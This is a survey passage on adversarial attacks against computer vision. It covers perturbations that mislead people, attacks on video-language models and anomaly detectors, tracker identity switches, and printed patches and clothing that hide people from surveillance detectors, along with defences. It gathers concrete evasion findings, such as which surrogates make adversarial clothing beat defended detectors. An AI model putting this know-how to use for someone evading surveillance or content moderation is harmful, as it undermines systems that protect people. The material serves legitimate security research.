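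Adversarially trained networks are much better at predicting which perturbations will mislead people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, recruited 119 people online, showed them each image for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained. With untargeted perturbations of L2 size 30, about 90% of answers did not name the original animal. With targeted perturbations of the same size, people chose the target animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

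Perturbations of this size from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Blending in part of a photograph of the target animal also had almost no effect. Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to the results for untargeted perturbations, so the effect does not depend on extremely short glimpses. However, nobody in the experiment could study an image for several seconds.

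These people may not have been mistaken. An L2 size of 30 is equivalent to changing every value by about 20/255, five times the usual budget for robust ImageNet models. Guo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Florian Tramèr and others, which found that above a size of 20, pasting in another object is enough to change what people report. If a perturbation paints the outline of a frog into a photograph of a dog, "frog" may be a reasonable answer. Smaller perturbations had weaker effects, and people chose the target animal 10% of the time only once the size reached about 9, or 6/255 per value.

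The same problem affects robustness benchmarks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 images that AutoAttack made their best CIFAR-10 model misclassify at 8/255. That model leads RobustBench with 73.71% robust accuracy. Three members of the research team classified the images and were right about 64% of the time. If people recognised all the other test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole perturbed set would be 90.46%.

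Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the object in their label. For 39% of those, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. Leaving out all 727 raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49%, so some of its apparent failures are reasonable answers to a changed image. The estimate is rough because the study used three raters from the same team. CIFAR-10 photographs are also so small that changing a few pixels can change an animal's shape.

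### Attacking a brain without its gradients

Because no one can run backpropagation through a brain, researchers used networks to generate every perturbation in these experiments, so people and monkeys have faced only transferred attacks. Researchers do not accept a failed transfer attack as proof that a network is robust, and it does not prove that a person is robust either.

The fairest comparison is therefore with a network that also faces transferred perturbations. Gaziv and colleagues used a second adversarially trained network of the same design for this. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as they misled this network. This difference may still overstate human robustness, because perturbations should transfer better to a near-copy of the network that produced them than to a brain.

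A simulation in the 2025 monkey study shows how much an imperfect model can weaken an attack. Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey with artificial neurons taken from their own network, so that the only error came from fitting the model to recorded responses. Even with as many training images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended effects to side effects was five times lower than predicted. Perturbations computed with a better model of the brain could therefore have much stronger effects than those tested so far.

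Some indirect evidence still favours biological vision. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) found that networks became more robust when trained to match activity recorded in seven areas of the human visual system. This suggests that the brain uses features that are harder to disturb than those an ordinary network learns, but it does not show how robust the brain itself is.

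To measure that, researchers would have to repeatedly update a model from people's answers and use it to compute new perturbations, as Guo and colleagues did with the monkey's neurons. They proposed such an experiment in 2022. For human brain scans, even the basic effect of targeted noise on the measured responses is unknown, according to *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025).

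## Perturbations spread over the frames of a video

A surveillance system analyses a stream of frames, which gives an attacker more values to perturb than a single image does. An event classifier that takes 32 colour frames of 224 × 224 pixels has about 4.8 million input values, 32 times as many as a classifier that takes one such frame. If the classifier were linear, a perturbation aligned with its weights would be about 2,195 times as effective as a random one of the same size, compared with 388 times for a single image.

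A perturbation may lose its effect when the model averages or compares frames, when the software skips the frames that carry it, or when compression smooths it away. Most attacks on video also require access to the video file or stream.

### The attack on a clip

In symbols, with x₁ to x_T for the frames, δ₁ to δ_T for their perturbations and S for the rule that selects frames, the attacker's problem is

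$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T} L\big(\theta,\,S(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_T+\delta_T),\,y\big)\quad\text{with }\|\delta_t\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\text{ for every }t.$$

Perturbing every frame separately gives an attacker the most freedom but takes the most computation. The attacker can instead perturb only a few frames, setting δ to zero in the others, but this fails if the software skips the altered frames. According to *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025), most video-language models take a fixed number of frames, such as 16 or 32, or sample at a low fixed rate. In a one-minute clip, 32 evenly spaced frames are almost two seconds apart, so the model receives at most one frame from any given second. The attacker can also repeat one pattern in every frame, so that δ₁ = δ₂ = … = δ_T. The pattern is then present whichever frames the software selects, but the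 attacker cannot tailor it to each frame.

Some newer models choose the frames that seem most relevant to the user's question. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025) showed that a small perturbation over the whole video can make such a model skip the relevant part.

Changing a few frames can be enough to mislead action recognition models, which name the activity in a clip. In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) trained one program to choose frames and another to choose small regions within them. After each change, they queried the target model for its confidence, so the method requires access to the model's scores. On three widely used networks, the attack succeeded on 81% to 100% of the videos and needed between 238 and 8,710 queries on average, depending on the network, dataset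 and type of distortion.

### From image models to video models

Attackers can use an image model as the surrogate instead of a video model, perturbing each frame and then reassembling the clip. Ramesh Babu and colleagues cite early work that used ImageNet-trained networks to reduce the number of queries in a video attack, which suggested that image and video models have similar middle-layer features. Researchers later built attacks that transfer directly from images to videos, including GCMA (2023), which uses a generator.

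GCMA has little effect on newer models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *CAVALRY-V* at a budget of 16/255 on seven models that answer questions about videos. The five open models had clean scores between 1.45 and 1.72, and GCMA lowered them by only 0.01 or 0.02 points. Their own generator, which they trained first on images and then on frames from the same video, lowered the average score of all seven models from 1.63 to 1.47, about 10%. The 22.8% improvement they report compares this drop with the drop from the best earlier attack. On GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, the two drops were 0.18 and 0.17 points.

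A single pattern repeated in every frame lowered the average score by 0.13 points, almost as much as the new generator's 0.16. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also measured how closely perturbations followed the motion in the video, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their own perturbations scored 0.84. Those of an earlier attack, AnyAttack, scored −4.07 but still lowered the average score by 0.11, so a perturbation does not have to move with the scene to have an effect.

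### Perturbations computed on open video models

Many developers build their systems on a video foundation model, a large, publicly downloadable network trained on general footage. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could mislead these systems using only the public model, without knowing their task or training data.

The TVA attack needs no labels. The foundation model turns each frame into an embedding, and the attack perturbs the clip until these embeddings differ strongly from those of the clean frames. It also makes the embeddings of neighbouring frames less alike, because many video models rely on smooth changes over time. The perturbation budget was 8/255 in all but one test.

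The first of the 24 tasks was to find when actions start and end in a long video. Three systems used the foundation model VideoMAE with its weights unchanged, and their average precision fell from about 50% to below 0.5%. The precision of AdaTAD, a fourth system whose developers had adjusted those weights, fell from 53.2% to 4.1%. The plain iterated attack already reduced the first three to between 7% and 8% and AdaTAD to 21.1%. The attacker had the exact weights of a large part of each of the first three systems, so the test on them was close to a white-box attack.

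The other 23 tasks consisted of questions about videos. For these tasks, the success rate is the share of correct answers that became wrong. The table gives this rate in per cent for some tasks from the larger of the two question sets. The surrogate was LanguageBind for VideoLLaVA and SigLIP for LLaVA-NeXT.

| Task | VideoLLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained action | 79.0 | 74.5 |
| Object interaction | 68.0 | 71.9 |
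| Action prediction | 61.2 | 73.2 |
| Object shuffle | 35.8 | 15.6 |
| Moving direction | 18.0 | 77.2 |
| Object existence | 13.2 | 36.6 |
| Egocentric navigation | 7.7 | 29.6 |
| Reported average, all tasks | 42.1 | 52.8 |

On VideoLLaVA, TVA was weakest on questions about first-person navigation and whether an object was present. On both tasks, the plain iterated attack did slightly better. A low success rate on one model does not show that a task is safe on others, since questions about the direction of movement were among the hardest to attack on VideoLLaVA and the easiest on LLaVA-NeXT. The study did not compare the attack with random noise, so some of the successes may be answers that any disturbance would have changed.

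SigLIP is an image model, so the results for LLaVA-NeXT also show how well perturbations can transfer from images to video. The ordinary momentum attack reached 51.5% on LLaVA-NeXT, about one point less than TVA. With LanguageBind as the surrogate, it reached 25.8%, and TVA's additions for video mattered much more.

On the remaining three tasks, the average success rate ranged from 48.4% to 61.4% across three pairs of surrogate and victim models. Questions about the steps of a procedure were the hardest to attack, with success rates of 21% to 40%. In a separate test of action recognition at 16/255, perturbations computed on SigLIP succeeded on 48.8% of questions against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% against GPT-5 mini.

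*VidDoS* (2026), by contrast, found that faint noise varying from frame to frame had a negligible effect because video-language models average over time and filter out fine detail. One concentrated pattern repeated in every frame still worked. But the attack was meant to waste computing time by making models write very long answers. With the repeated pattern, VideoLLaVA produced about 463 tokens (word fragments) instead of 31. Noise that does not make answers longer may still change a short answer.

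### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector scores each part of a video for how unusual it is, which lets operators find fights or accidents without a separate classifier for each kind of event. In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) attacked seven such detectors on up to five datasets, raising the scores of normal frames and lowering those of abnormal ones.

The performance measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%. The detectors' AUROC was between 80.5% and 98.7% on clean videos and between 0.0% and 12.1% under attack. An AUROC near zero means that the detector rates almost every normal frame as more suspicious than almost every abnormal one.

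The budget was only 0.5/255, half a brightness step, so a perturbation would normally have to be larger to survive in a video file.

The result also depends on which score the attack targets. These detectors usually learn from videos with a single label, "normal" or "abnormal", and the score for the whole video is the highest score of any part. If three parts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the gradient of the video's score passes only through the first, so the attack does not target the second until its score becomes the highest. At 2/255, an attack on the video's score left one detector with an AUROC of 45% to 51% on abnormal videos, while an attack on every part's score reduced it to below 1%. A test that used only the first attack would greatly overestimate the detector's robustness.

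### Why a few shifted boxes can break a track

A tracker predicts where each object will be in the next frame and looks for a box that overlaps the prediction. The prediction usually comes from a Kalman filter, which estimates position and speed from earlier boxes and corrects both with each new box. If no box matches, the tracker keeps the track for a while in case the detector has missed the object.

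This memory makes it hard to erase someone by hiding them from the detector. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) used settings recommended for video at 30 frames per second, under which the tracker deletes a track after 60 frames without a match and starts a new one after six frames of steady detections. An attacker who only removes boxes must therefore succeed in 60 consecutive frames. The researchers concluded that this takes a success rate of over 98% per frame, since 59 out of 60 is 98.3%. If the attack's success in each frame were independent of the others, even that rate would produce 60 successive misses only 36% of the time.

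Shifting a box takes far fewer frames because it corrupts the tracker's estimate of the person's speed. Suppose a person stands still, their box is 60 pixels wide, and a simple tracker assumes that the last movement will repeat. In one frame, the attacker shifts the box 20 pixels to the left. The tracker predicts another 20-pixel shift, but the detector correctly reports the person at the original position, 40 pixels from the prediction. The two boxes share only a fifth of their combined area. If the tracker requires more overlap than that, it treats the person as someone new.

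A Kalman filter gives each new box only partial weight, so attacking one frame is often not enough. In 20 driving clips that Jia, Lu and colleagues selected as suitable, the attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded almost every time, whereas hiding the object for three frames succeeded at most 25% of the time. The abandoned track can continue for up to two seconds without its object.

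Attacks can also make a tracker swap two people's identities. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that perturbs frames in which two pedestrians overlap. It succeeded on 90% to 96% of the tracks with about four perturbed frames on average, and a swap could last until the end of the video. These rates cover only people who overlapped sufficiently with someone else, which was about 80% of people in most scenes. The attack required full knowledge of the tracker.

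One of the two trackers compared people's appearance as well as their position, but this did not prevent the swap. It stores a running average of each person's appearance,

$$a_t=\alpha\,a_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,f_t,$$

where f is the appearance in the newest matched box. If α is 0.9, ten frames of the wrong person reduce the original person's share of the average to 35%. The tracker then has more reason to keep following the wrong person.

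In the same study, simply hiding a pedestrian in at most 20 frames broke 62% to 93% of tracks. This is far more than expected from the 60-frame calculation, probably because the other pedestrian's box took over the unmatched track. Crowds therefore make tracking easier to disrupt.

A tracker can fail even if nobody alters the video. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) tested whether a person or vehicle could pass its identity number to another just by how it moved. In simulation, this worked every time against the tracker used to compute the paths and up to 93% of the time against five others. In real-world tests with simpler movements, the success rate reached 45%. Cleaning the images cannot prevent this, because the detector's boxes are already correct.

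### Whether many frames protect the system

A camera records dozens of frames as someone walks past, so an attack that hides the person in most frames may still fail in at least one. If a detector finds the person in 30% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one detection in 30 frames is 1 − 0.7³⁰, or 99.998%.

Neighbouring video frames are correlated. At 30 frames per second, they show the same person in nearly the same pose, at the same distance and in the same light, so a network usually gives similar results for them. An attacker who perturbs the whole clip also tries to cause the same error in every frame.

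If the 30 frames provide only as much protection as m independent frames, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.7ᵐ. This is 97% for m = 10, 66% for m = 3 and 30% for m = 1. Sampling also reduces the chance. A system that analyses only three of the 30 frames has at most a 66% chance of a detection, even if those three are independent.

An average rate can also hide differences between scenes. Suppose the detector misses the person in every frame in half of all scenes, and finds the person in 60% of frames in the other half. The average is still 30%, but half of the people go undetected however many frames the system analyses.

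With the tracker settings above, the system needs six detections in a row to start a track. If detections were independent between frames, the chance of such a run within 30 frames would be about 1.3%. If detection either succeeded in all 30 frames or failed in all of them, the chance would be 30%. Correlation between frames therefore hurts a system that reacts to a single detection but can help one that waits for several.

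None of these video studies reports how strongly failures in neighbouring frames are correlated, but several show attacks that succeed on nearly all frames. An AUROC close to zero is possible only if the attack affects almost every frame, and the action detectors attacked through VideoMAE lost almost all their precision over whole videos. Errors made without an attack can also persist across frames, as Dumitru and Spînu found with number plates.

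The argument is stronger when the attacker cannot edit the video. Jia, Lu and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which adversarial images misled a detector throughout a digital sequence but failed in most frames of a physical test.

### Defences built for video

Adversarial training is harder for video than for images, partly because the training videos often lack labels for individual frames. Nafez and colleagues therefore first train an anomaly detector without adversarial perturbations and use it to label 16-frame pieces of the abnormal videos. Because many of these labels are wrong, they also create artificial anomalies by distorting a moving region in normal videos, where they know exactly which frames they changed. They then train the detector on perturbed versions of all the pieces.

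The resulting detector, FrameShield, had an AUROC of 76.2% to 87.1% under the attack that reduced the other detectors to 12.1% or less. AutoAttack lowered its AUROC on three of the datasets to between 72.1% and 74.7%. On clean videos it scored between 78.9% and 97.1%, usually several points below the best undefended detectors.

These figures include normal videos, which makes the task easier. Within abnormal videos from UCF-Crime, a dataset of real surveillance footage, FrameShield scored 60.1% without an attack and 53.4% with one, so it hardly distinguished the part showing the crime from the rest. The undefended detectors scored 60.3% to 69.3% on clean footage, which is not much better.

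The protection also covers only perturbations of 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the usual limit for small photographs. When Nafez and colleagues trained with 1/255 or 2/255, the detector did little better than guessing even on clean videos. They attribute this to the large number of values in a clip, which makes the total perturbation large and the training unstable.

Processing the frames before analysis is a defence that takes less computation. Lu and colleagues tried shifting frames in time, dropping some, smoothing and resampling. This raised the average precision of the four action detectors under attack from about 1% to 13.1%, still far below the roughly 50% they reached without an attack. When the attacker averaged gradients over the same kinds of processing, average precision fell to 10.1%. The test did not include the video compression that cameras normally apply.

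VideoPure extends diffusion purification to video by cleaning all frames together and using the estimated motion between them to keep the result consistent. In *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) compared it with ten image defences on five video-language models that sampled 32 frames. Some of their attacks hid a short violent, criminal or sexual scene from the frame sampling, and others placed it visibly in every frame, rather than relying on faint perturbations. The researchers used only videos in which the undefended model had missed the scene.

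In most of the 825 combinations of model, defence, attack and content, the defence recovered fewer than 10% of the missed scenes, and VideoPure did no better than the image defences. No defence applied after sampling can restore frames that the model never received. Sampling also leaves such large gaps between frames that VideoPure has no continuous motion to use.

The models also missed scenes that appeared in every sampled frame and that a human moderator would have noticed immediately. To reduce computation, these models compress the frames into a smaller set of internal values. When Zhu and colleagues removed this compression stage in a separate test, they confirmed that it was discarding the evidence of those scenes.

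These defences were designed for faint perturbations, but the results do not measure how well they work against them. For the attacks tested, the choice of model explained 25.4% of the variation in detection rates, while the choice of defence explained only 3.1%.

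## Printed patterns seen by real cameras

Someone in front of a surveillance camera usually cannot edit the video, but can bring a printed pattern into the camera's view. The pattern has to work even though the attacker only partly controls the distance, angle and lighting.

### From the print to the pixels

A printer reproduces only some colours accurately. Shadows change the brightness of the print, the lens blurs it, the sensor adds noise, the camera's image processor adjusts the result, and video compression discards faint detail. Several of these steps can change the picture more than a perturbation of 8/255 does.

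Distance removes fine detail even with a perfect camera. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that neighbouring colours mix when a pattern shrinks in the picture. If a pattern of 300 × 300 values covers only 30 × 30 pixels of the frame, each pixel averages 100 printed values. A perturbation that randomly adds or subtracts 8 brightness steps at each value then typically changes the average by 8/√100, or 0.8 of a step, which rounding may erase. Angle matters too, because a flat print turned 60 degrees away from the camera appears half as wide.

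Cameras also vary in how they process images. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) added perturbations to unprocessed sensor data and found that each image processor altered the same perturbation differently. Perturbations designed for one processor succeeded more than 87% of the time with that processor and less than 8% of the time with the others.

Early work found that adversarial images can survive being photographed with a phone, but it used prints held almost straight on to the camera. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) cites later tests in which ordinary perturbations failed once the viewpoint, light and camera noise varied.

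### Averaging over viewing conditions

Athalye and colleagues' solution was to include the viewing conditions in the calculation. Instead of raising the loss for one image, the attacker raises the average loss over many simulated views of it:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta,\,t(x+\delta),\,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d\big(t(x+\delta),\,t(x)\big)\big].$$

Here t is one simulated view, with its own rotation, distance, brightness and noise, and T is the range of views the program randomly samples from. The second term measures how different the perturbed object looks, and λ sets that term's weight. The program averages gradients over a new random batch of views at each step, as it would average over random runs when attacking a diffusion purifier.

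Suppose one perturbation raises the loss by 6 in one view out of ten and has no effect in the others, while a second raises it by 2 in all ten. An attack optimized for that one view would produce the first perturbation, but an attack optimized for the average over all ten would produce the second, because it raises the average loss by 2 rather than 0.6.

In simulation, perturbed images made with this method received the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of random views. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the rate was 83.4%. Athalye and colleagues then made two physical objects, a toy turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each from different viewpoints. A classifier gave the turtle the chosen label in 82% of its photographs and recognised it correctly in 2%. For the baseball, the rates were 59% and 10%.

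The method generally needs a larger perturbation to work across a wider range of views, and the simulated range only approximates what a real camera will record.

### Why a visible patch is a different threat

Most printed attacks abandon faintness altogether. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers a limited area and can take any colours within it. In symbols,

$$x_{\text{adv}}=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p,$$

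where p is the pattern, m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies values pixel by pixel. The attacker's limit is the area of m, whereas a perturbation budget limits the change to each value.

A patch covering a small part of an image can change a classifier's score by a similar amount to faint noise over the whole image. For example, in a linear classifier with 150,528 inputs and an average weight of 0.01, noise of 8/255 over the whole image can move the score by about 47. A patch covering 5% of the image can move it by about 38 if it changes the values there by half the brightness range on average.

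A patch also loses less of its effect on the way to the network. In the earlier example, where each pixel averages 100 printed values, random changes of 120 brightness steps would still leave a typical change of 12 steps in each pixel, compared with 0.8 for the faint noise. The main disadvantage for the attacker is that anyone can see the patch.

### Person detectors in simulation

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) introduced the first well-known patch against person detectors in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. Earlier researchers had attacked the detection of stop signs, which all look much the same, while people differ in clothing, size and pose. Thys and colleagues digitally placed their patch on people in test photographs. They counted only people whom the detector had found without a patch, so its recall, the share of people it found, started at 100%. Recall fell to 26.46%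 with their patch but only to 87.14% with a patch of random noise, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect.

Thys and colleagues wrote that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector of a completely different design. Bagley and colleagues later measured transfer with newer patches computed on YOLOv2, the detector Thys and colleagues had attacked. They used average precision, which combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. Their strongest patch reduced average precision from 100% to 16.3% on YOLOv2, but only to between 33.9% and 77.8% on seven detectors not used to compute the patch. Random noise alone reduced it to 77.7% on one of the seven, so a test without a noise control would have overstated the transfer.

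More recent simulations show higher transfer. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) rendered people in varied poses wearing patterned clothing and counted how often each of eight detectors missed them. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent. The last column shows the approach of Thys and colleagues, which Yan and colleagues adapted to cover clothing.

| Victim detector | Yan, computed on Faster R-CNN | Yan, computed on YOLOv8 | Thys, computed on Faster R-CNN |
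|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93.0 | 53.7 | 2.7 |
| YOLOv8 | 66.1 | 66.9 | 47.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 95.6 | 78.7 | 1.3 |
| RetinaNet | 89.7 | 58.0 | 6.1 |
| SSD | 78.4 | 57.1 | 36.6 |
| YOLOv3 | 40.3 | 24.6 | 3.8 |
| YOLOv9 | 56.3 | 13.6 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | 95.6 | 68.5 | 5.9 |

The pattern computed on Faster R-CNN transferred to Mask R-CNN, a close relative, and to FCOS without any loss, but it worked much less well on two of the three YOLO models. The choice of surrogate therefore matters as much for patches as for faint perturbations.

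Some of these successes are probably ordinary misses. The older approach failed almost completely on the detector its pattern was computed on, yet YOLOv8 missed 47.8% of the people and SSD missed 36.6%. When Yan and colleagues used the same approach to compute a pattern on YOLOv8, YOLOv8 missed only 28.4%. YOLOv8 and SSD may have trouble with rendered people in unusual poses, and the comparison has no control with plain clothing. The last column also does not show that the original patch never worked, since its developers designed it for a different use.

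### What remains on camera

Thys and colleagues filmed a printed version of their patch and reported that it seemed to work quite well, but they did not count successes. Later studies give figures for both simulated and camera tests. In one of the first, reported by the journalist Mikael Thalen, researchers at Northeastern University, IBM and MIT tested a T-shirt. Another, *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), inserted patches into images, then printed the patches and placed them in front of a camera.

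| Test | In simulation | On camera |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that receive a chosen label (Athalye) | 83.4% of views, 200 objects | 82% and 59%, two objects |
| T-shirt, attack success | 79% | 63% |
| Patches, fall in YOLOv3's confidence | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Patches, fall in Faster R-CNN's confidence | 0.21 | 0.05 |

In the 2025 test, printed patches had only about a fifth to a quarter of the effect of digital ones. YOLOv3's average confidence was 0.96 without a patch, 0.55 with a digital patch and 0.88 with a printed one, and both detectors still found all the objects. The test covered two older attack methods, and better methods lose less of their effect when printed.

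*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest camera result. An undefended Faster R-CNN missed people wearing the adversarial clothes in 96% of frames, averaged over all viewing directions. A pattern that covers most of the body stays partly visible as the wearer turns, while a single patch disappears from view. However, only two people wore the clothes, and the frames came from videos of them turning round or walking, so the test contains few independent cases. The researchers also tested the pattern on the same detector they had used to compute it.

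Few studies report how well printed patterns filmed by real cameras transfer to unseen detectors. Bagley and colleagues tested this but wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". If other teams also leave out such failures, the published record makes printed attacks look more transferable than they are.

The patches gave erratic results on camera, even though they were designed with full knowledge of the detector. Comparisons between patches used life-sized cardboard figures so that pose, light and position stayed the same. The effect generally weakened as the distance grew from 2 to 9 metres, with unexplained exceptions. The detector also became less confident about figures without a patch as the camera moved away, so a miss at long range may have nothing to do with the pattern. In tests with real people, the patches usually failed when the person turned or changed position.

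Such controlled tests are rare because they take so much work, which is why *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors entirely in simulation. But a simulation can have errors that don't show up in an average. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructed real scenes in three dimensions from photographs, placed a fixed patch in them, and compared the results with real photographs of seven scenes. Its success rates agreed with the photographs 99.30% of the time, compared with 93.54% for the usual method, which distorts a flat image of the patch and pastes it in.

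The gap was much larger for close views from the side, where the flat method could predict high success even though the real patch almost never worked. In a further 87 reconstructed scenes, Yuan and Zhang found that success often dropped sharply outside a narrow range of views. They propose reporting that range, which they call the operational envelope, instead of a single success rate. For a fixed camera, it is useful to know how much of a person's path falls within the envelope.

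Public demonstrations in 2026 give even less basis for an estimate. TechSpot reported that a security professional declared success after driving a patterned car past a surveillance camera at the DEF CON conference in August, but Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes tests in which the pattern worked only sometimes. Neither article gives a success rate over repeated drives. According to 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, a reporter watched an artist's shirt make a detector stop marking its wearer as a person. However, the artist used a generic open-source detector (Weckert, 2026, *Digital Camouflage*), and the shirt's effect on deployed government systems has not been measured.

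### Finding the patch and removing it

Because a patch has to appear somewhere in the picture, many defences try to locate it, paint over it or smooth it, and pass the cleaned image to the detector. Some use a second network trained on examples of patches. Others look for unusually busy texture, or use a generative model to find areas that do not resemble ordinary images.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors. Without a defence, the patches reduced average precision for people to 30.7%. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5% and took 71 milliseconds per image. PAD reached 76.1% but needed about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for live video.

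How accurately a defence located the patch was a poor measure of how well it protected against attacks. NAPGuard located patches most precisely, but NutNet prevented more attacks despite being only average at locating them. A defence can fail by leaving part of the patch visible or by removing part of the person. PAD did the latter in a test with printed patches, where it often mistook people for patches and performed worse than several defences it had beaten in simulation.

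One test used 30 kinds of printed patch and 540 frames from a phone camera. The attacks weakened as people stood farther away, with the detectors' average precision rising from 60% to 85%. Brighter light also helped the detectors. They did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera.

The performance of patch detectors also depends on their training examples. Zheng and colleagues retrained three detectors on a larger and more varied collection, which raised average precision by about 15 points. The gain was uneven. Against one kind of patch missing from the new collection, SAC improved from 4.2% to 71.3%, but another defence improved only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

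Zheng and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks bypassed many of the defences, while PAD remained relatively robust. They attribute PAD's robustness to its complex model, which makes it hard for an attack to compute useful gradients, and another defence's resistance to the randomness of a diffusion model. Both properties can cause gradient masking, so stronger attacks may still break these defences.

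The clothing test by Zhang and colleagues shows how much an attacker gains by including defended models among the surrogates. They designed one set of clothes using only the undefended Faster R-CNN, and another using three versions together: the undefended one, an adversarially trained one, and one that limits unusually strong internal values. The table shows the percentage of camera frames in which the detector missed the wearer.

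| Defence | Undefended surrogate | Three surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 5.5 | 64.8 |
| IDBD, filters busy areas | 25.0 | 69.5 |
| LGS, smooths busy areas | 28.1 | 82.8 |
| UDF, adds a protective frame | 72.7 | 81.3 |
| Jedi, repaints suspicious areas | 78.9 | 87.5 |
| NAPGuard, detects patches | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Adversarial training against faint perturbations protected surprisingly well against clothes whose patterns were computed without accounting for this defence, even though the patterns far exceeded the perturbation limit used in training. Most of that protection disappeared when the attacker included an adversarially trained model among the surrogates used to compute the patterns. Against these later clothes, none of the nine defences in the full test reduced the attack's success rate below 64.8%.

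With NAPGuard, success rates were identical to those for the undefended detector for all four sets of clothes in the study, which suggests that it never removed anything that affected the result. A network trained to find separate patches may not recognise a patterned shirt and trousers as a patch.

Results in simulation again did not reliably predict results on camera. Against the second set of clothes, Jedi had the highest average precision of the nine defences in simulation but only the fifth highest on camera.

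### Masking and comparing answers

Another kind of defence masks one region of the image at a time and runs the model on each masked copy. If the masks are large enough and cover every position, at least one hides the whole patch, whatever the patch looks like.

For a classifier, masking can guarantee that a successful patch attack is detectable. Let x be a clean image with the correct label y, x′ the same image with a patch, and m a mask that hides the patch. The two masked images are identical, m(x′) = m(x), because x and x′ differ only under the mask. If the model gives the label y to every masked copy of x, it must therefore also give y to at least one masked copy of x′. If the patch makes the model give a wrong label to the unmasked x′, the two labels differ and the program can issue a warning.

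*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) defines this kind of guarantee, called certified detection, in general terms. A clean image counts as certified if

$$\text{for every permitted }x':\quad f(x')=y\;\text{ or }\;w(x')=\text{warning},$$

where f is the classifier and w the warning function. The attacker may know everything about the defence. But the guarantee covers only images that pass the certification check, and only patches of the permitted size and number. It also allows false warnings, for example when a mask hides the one detail that identifies an object.

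In object detection, the main danger is that the detector misses a person, so the program can keep any convincing box that appears in a masked copy of the image. ObjectSeeker works this way and needs no information about the patch's shape, size or location. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it raised the share of objects certified by 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier methods, while performance on clean images fell by about 1%. A patch worn on the body is hard to defend against because a mask that hides it also hides part of the person, and the detector has to recognise the person from what remains.

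Zheng and colleagues compared ObjectSeeker with the other defences when each image contained one patch. On YOLOv3, average precision was 69.2% with ObjectSeeker, 87.4% with NutNet and 32.2% with no defence. NutNet did better against that attack, but it has no guarantee against future attacks. Masking also requires much more computation when there are several patches. If 100 masks can cover one patch in any position, covering two patches takes about 5,000 pairs of masks.

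ObjectSeeker's guarantee holds only for patches of limited size. *Adversarial Background* (Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues, 2025) tested an adversarial texture that covers the entire scene. In simulation, the texture reduced person-detection recall by 43 percentage points on an undefended detector and by 35 points with ObjectSeeker. This is consistent with ObjectSeeker's proof, because a mask that hid the whole texture would leave nothing to detect.

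Onoda and colleagues also filmed the attack on a large monitor, where it prevented detection in 70% of the frames. A monitor is flat and produces its own light, so the result is weak evidence of how well a texture spread over the walls and ground of a real street would work.

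## What a fooled model does to a surveillance system

Suppose the man at the gated yard wears a printed pattern that makes the detector miss him. The detector draws no box around him, so the system raises no alert. An operator could still see him on the live video, but probably won't be looking at it. The French railway SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen video operators, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of a trial of automated video analysis around the Paris 2024 Olympics.

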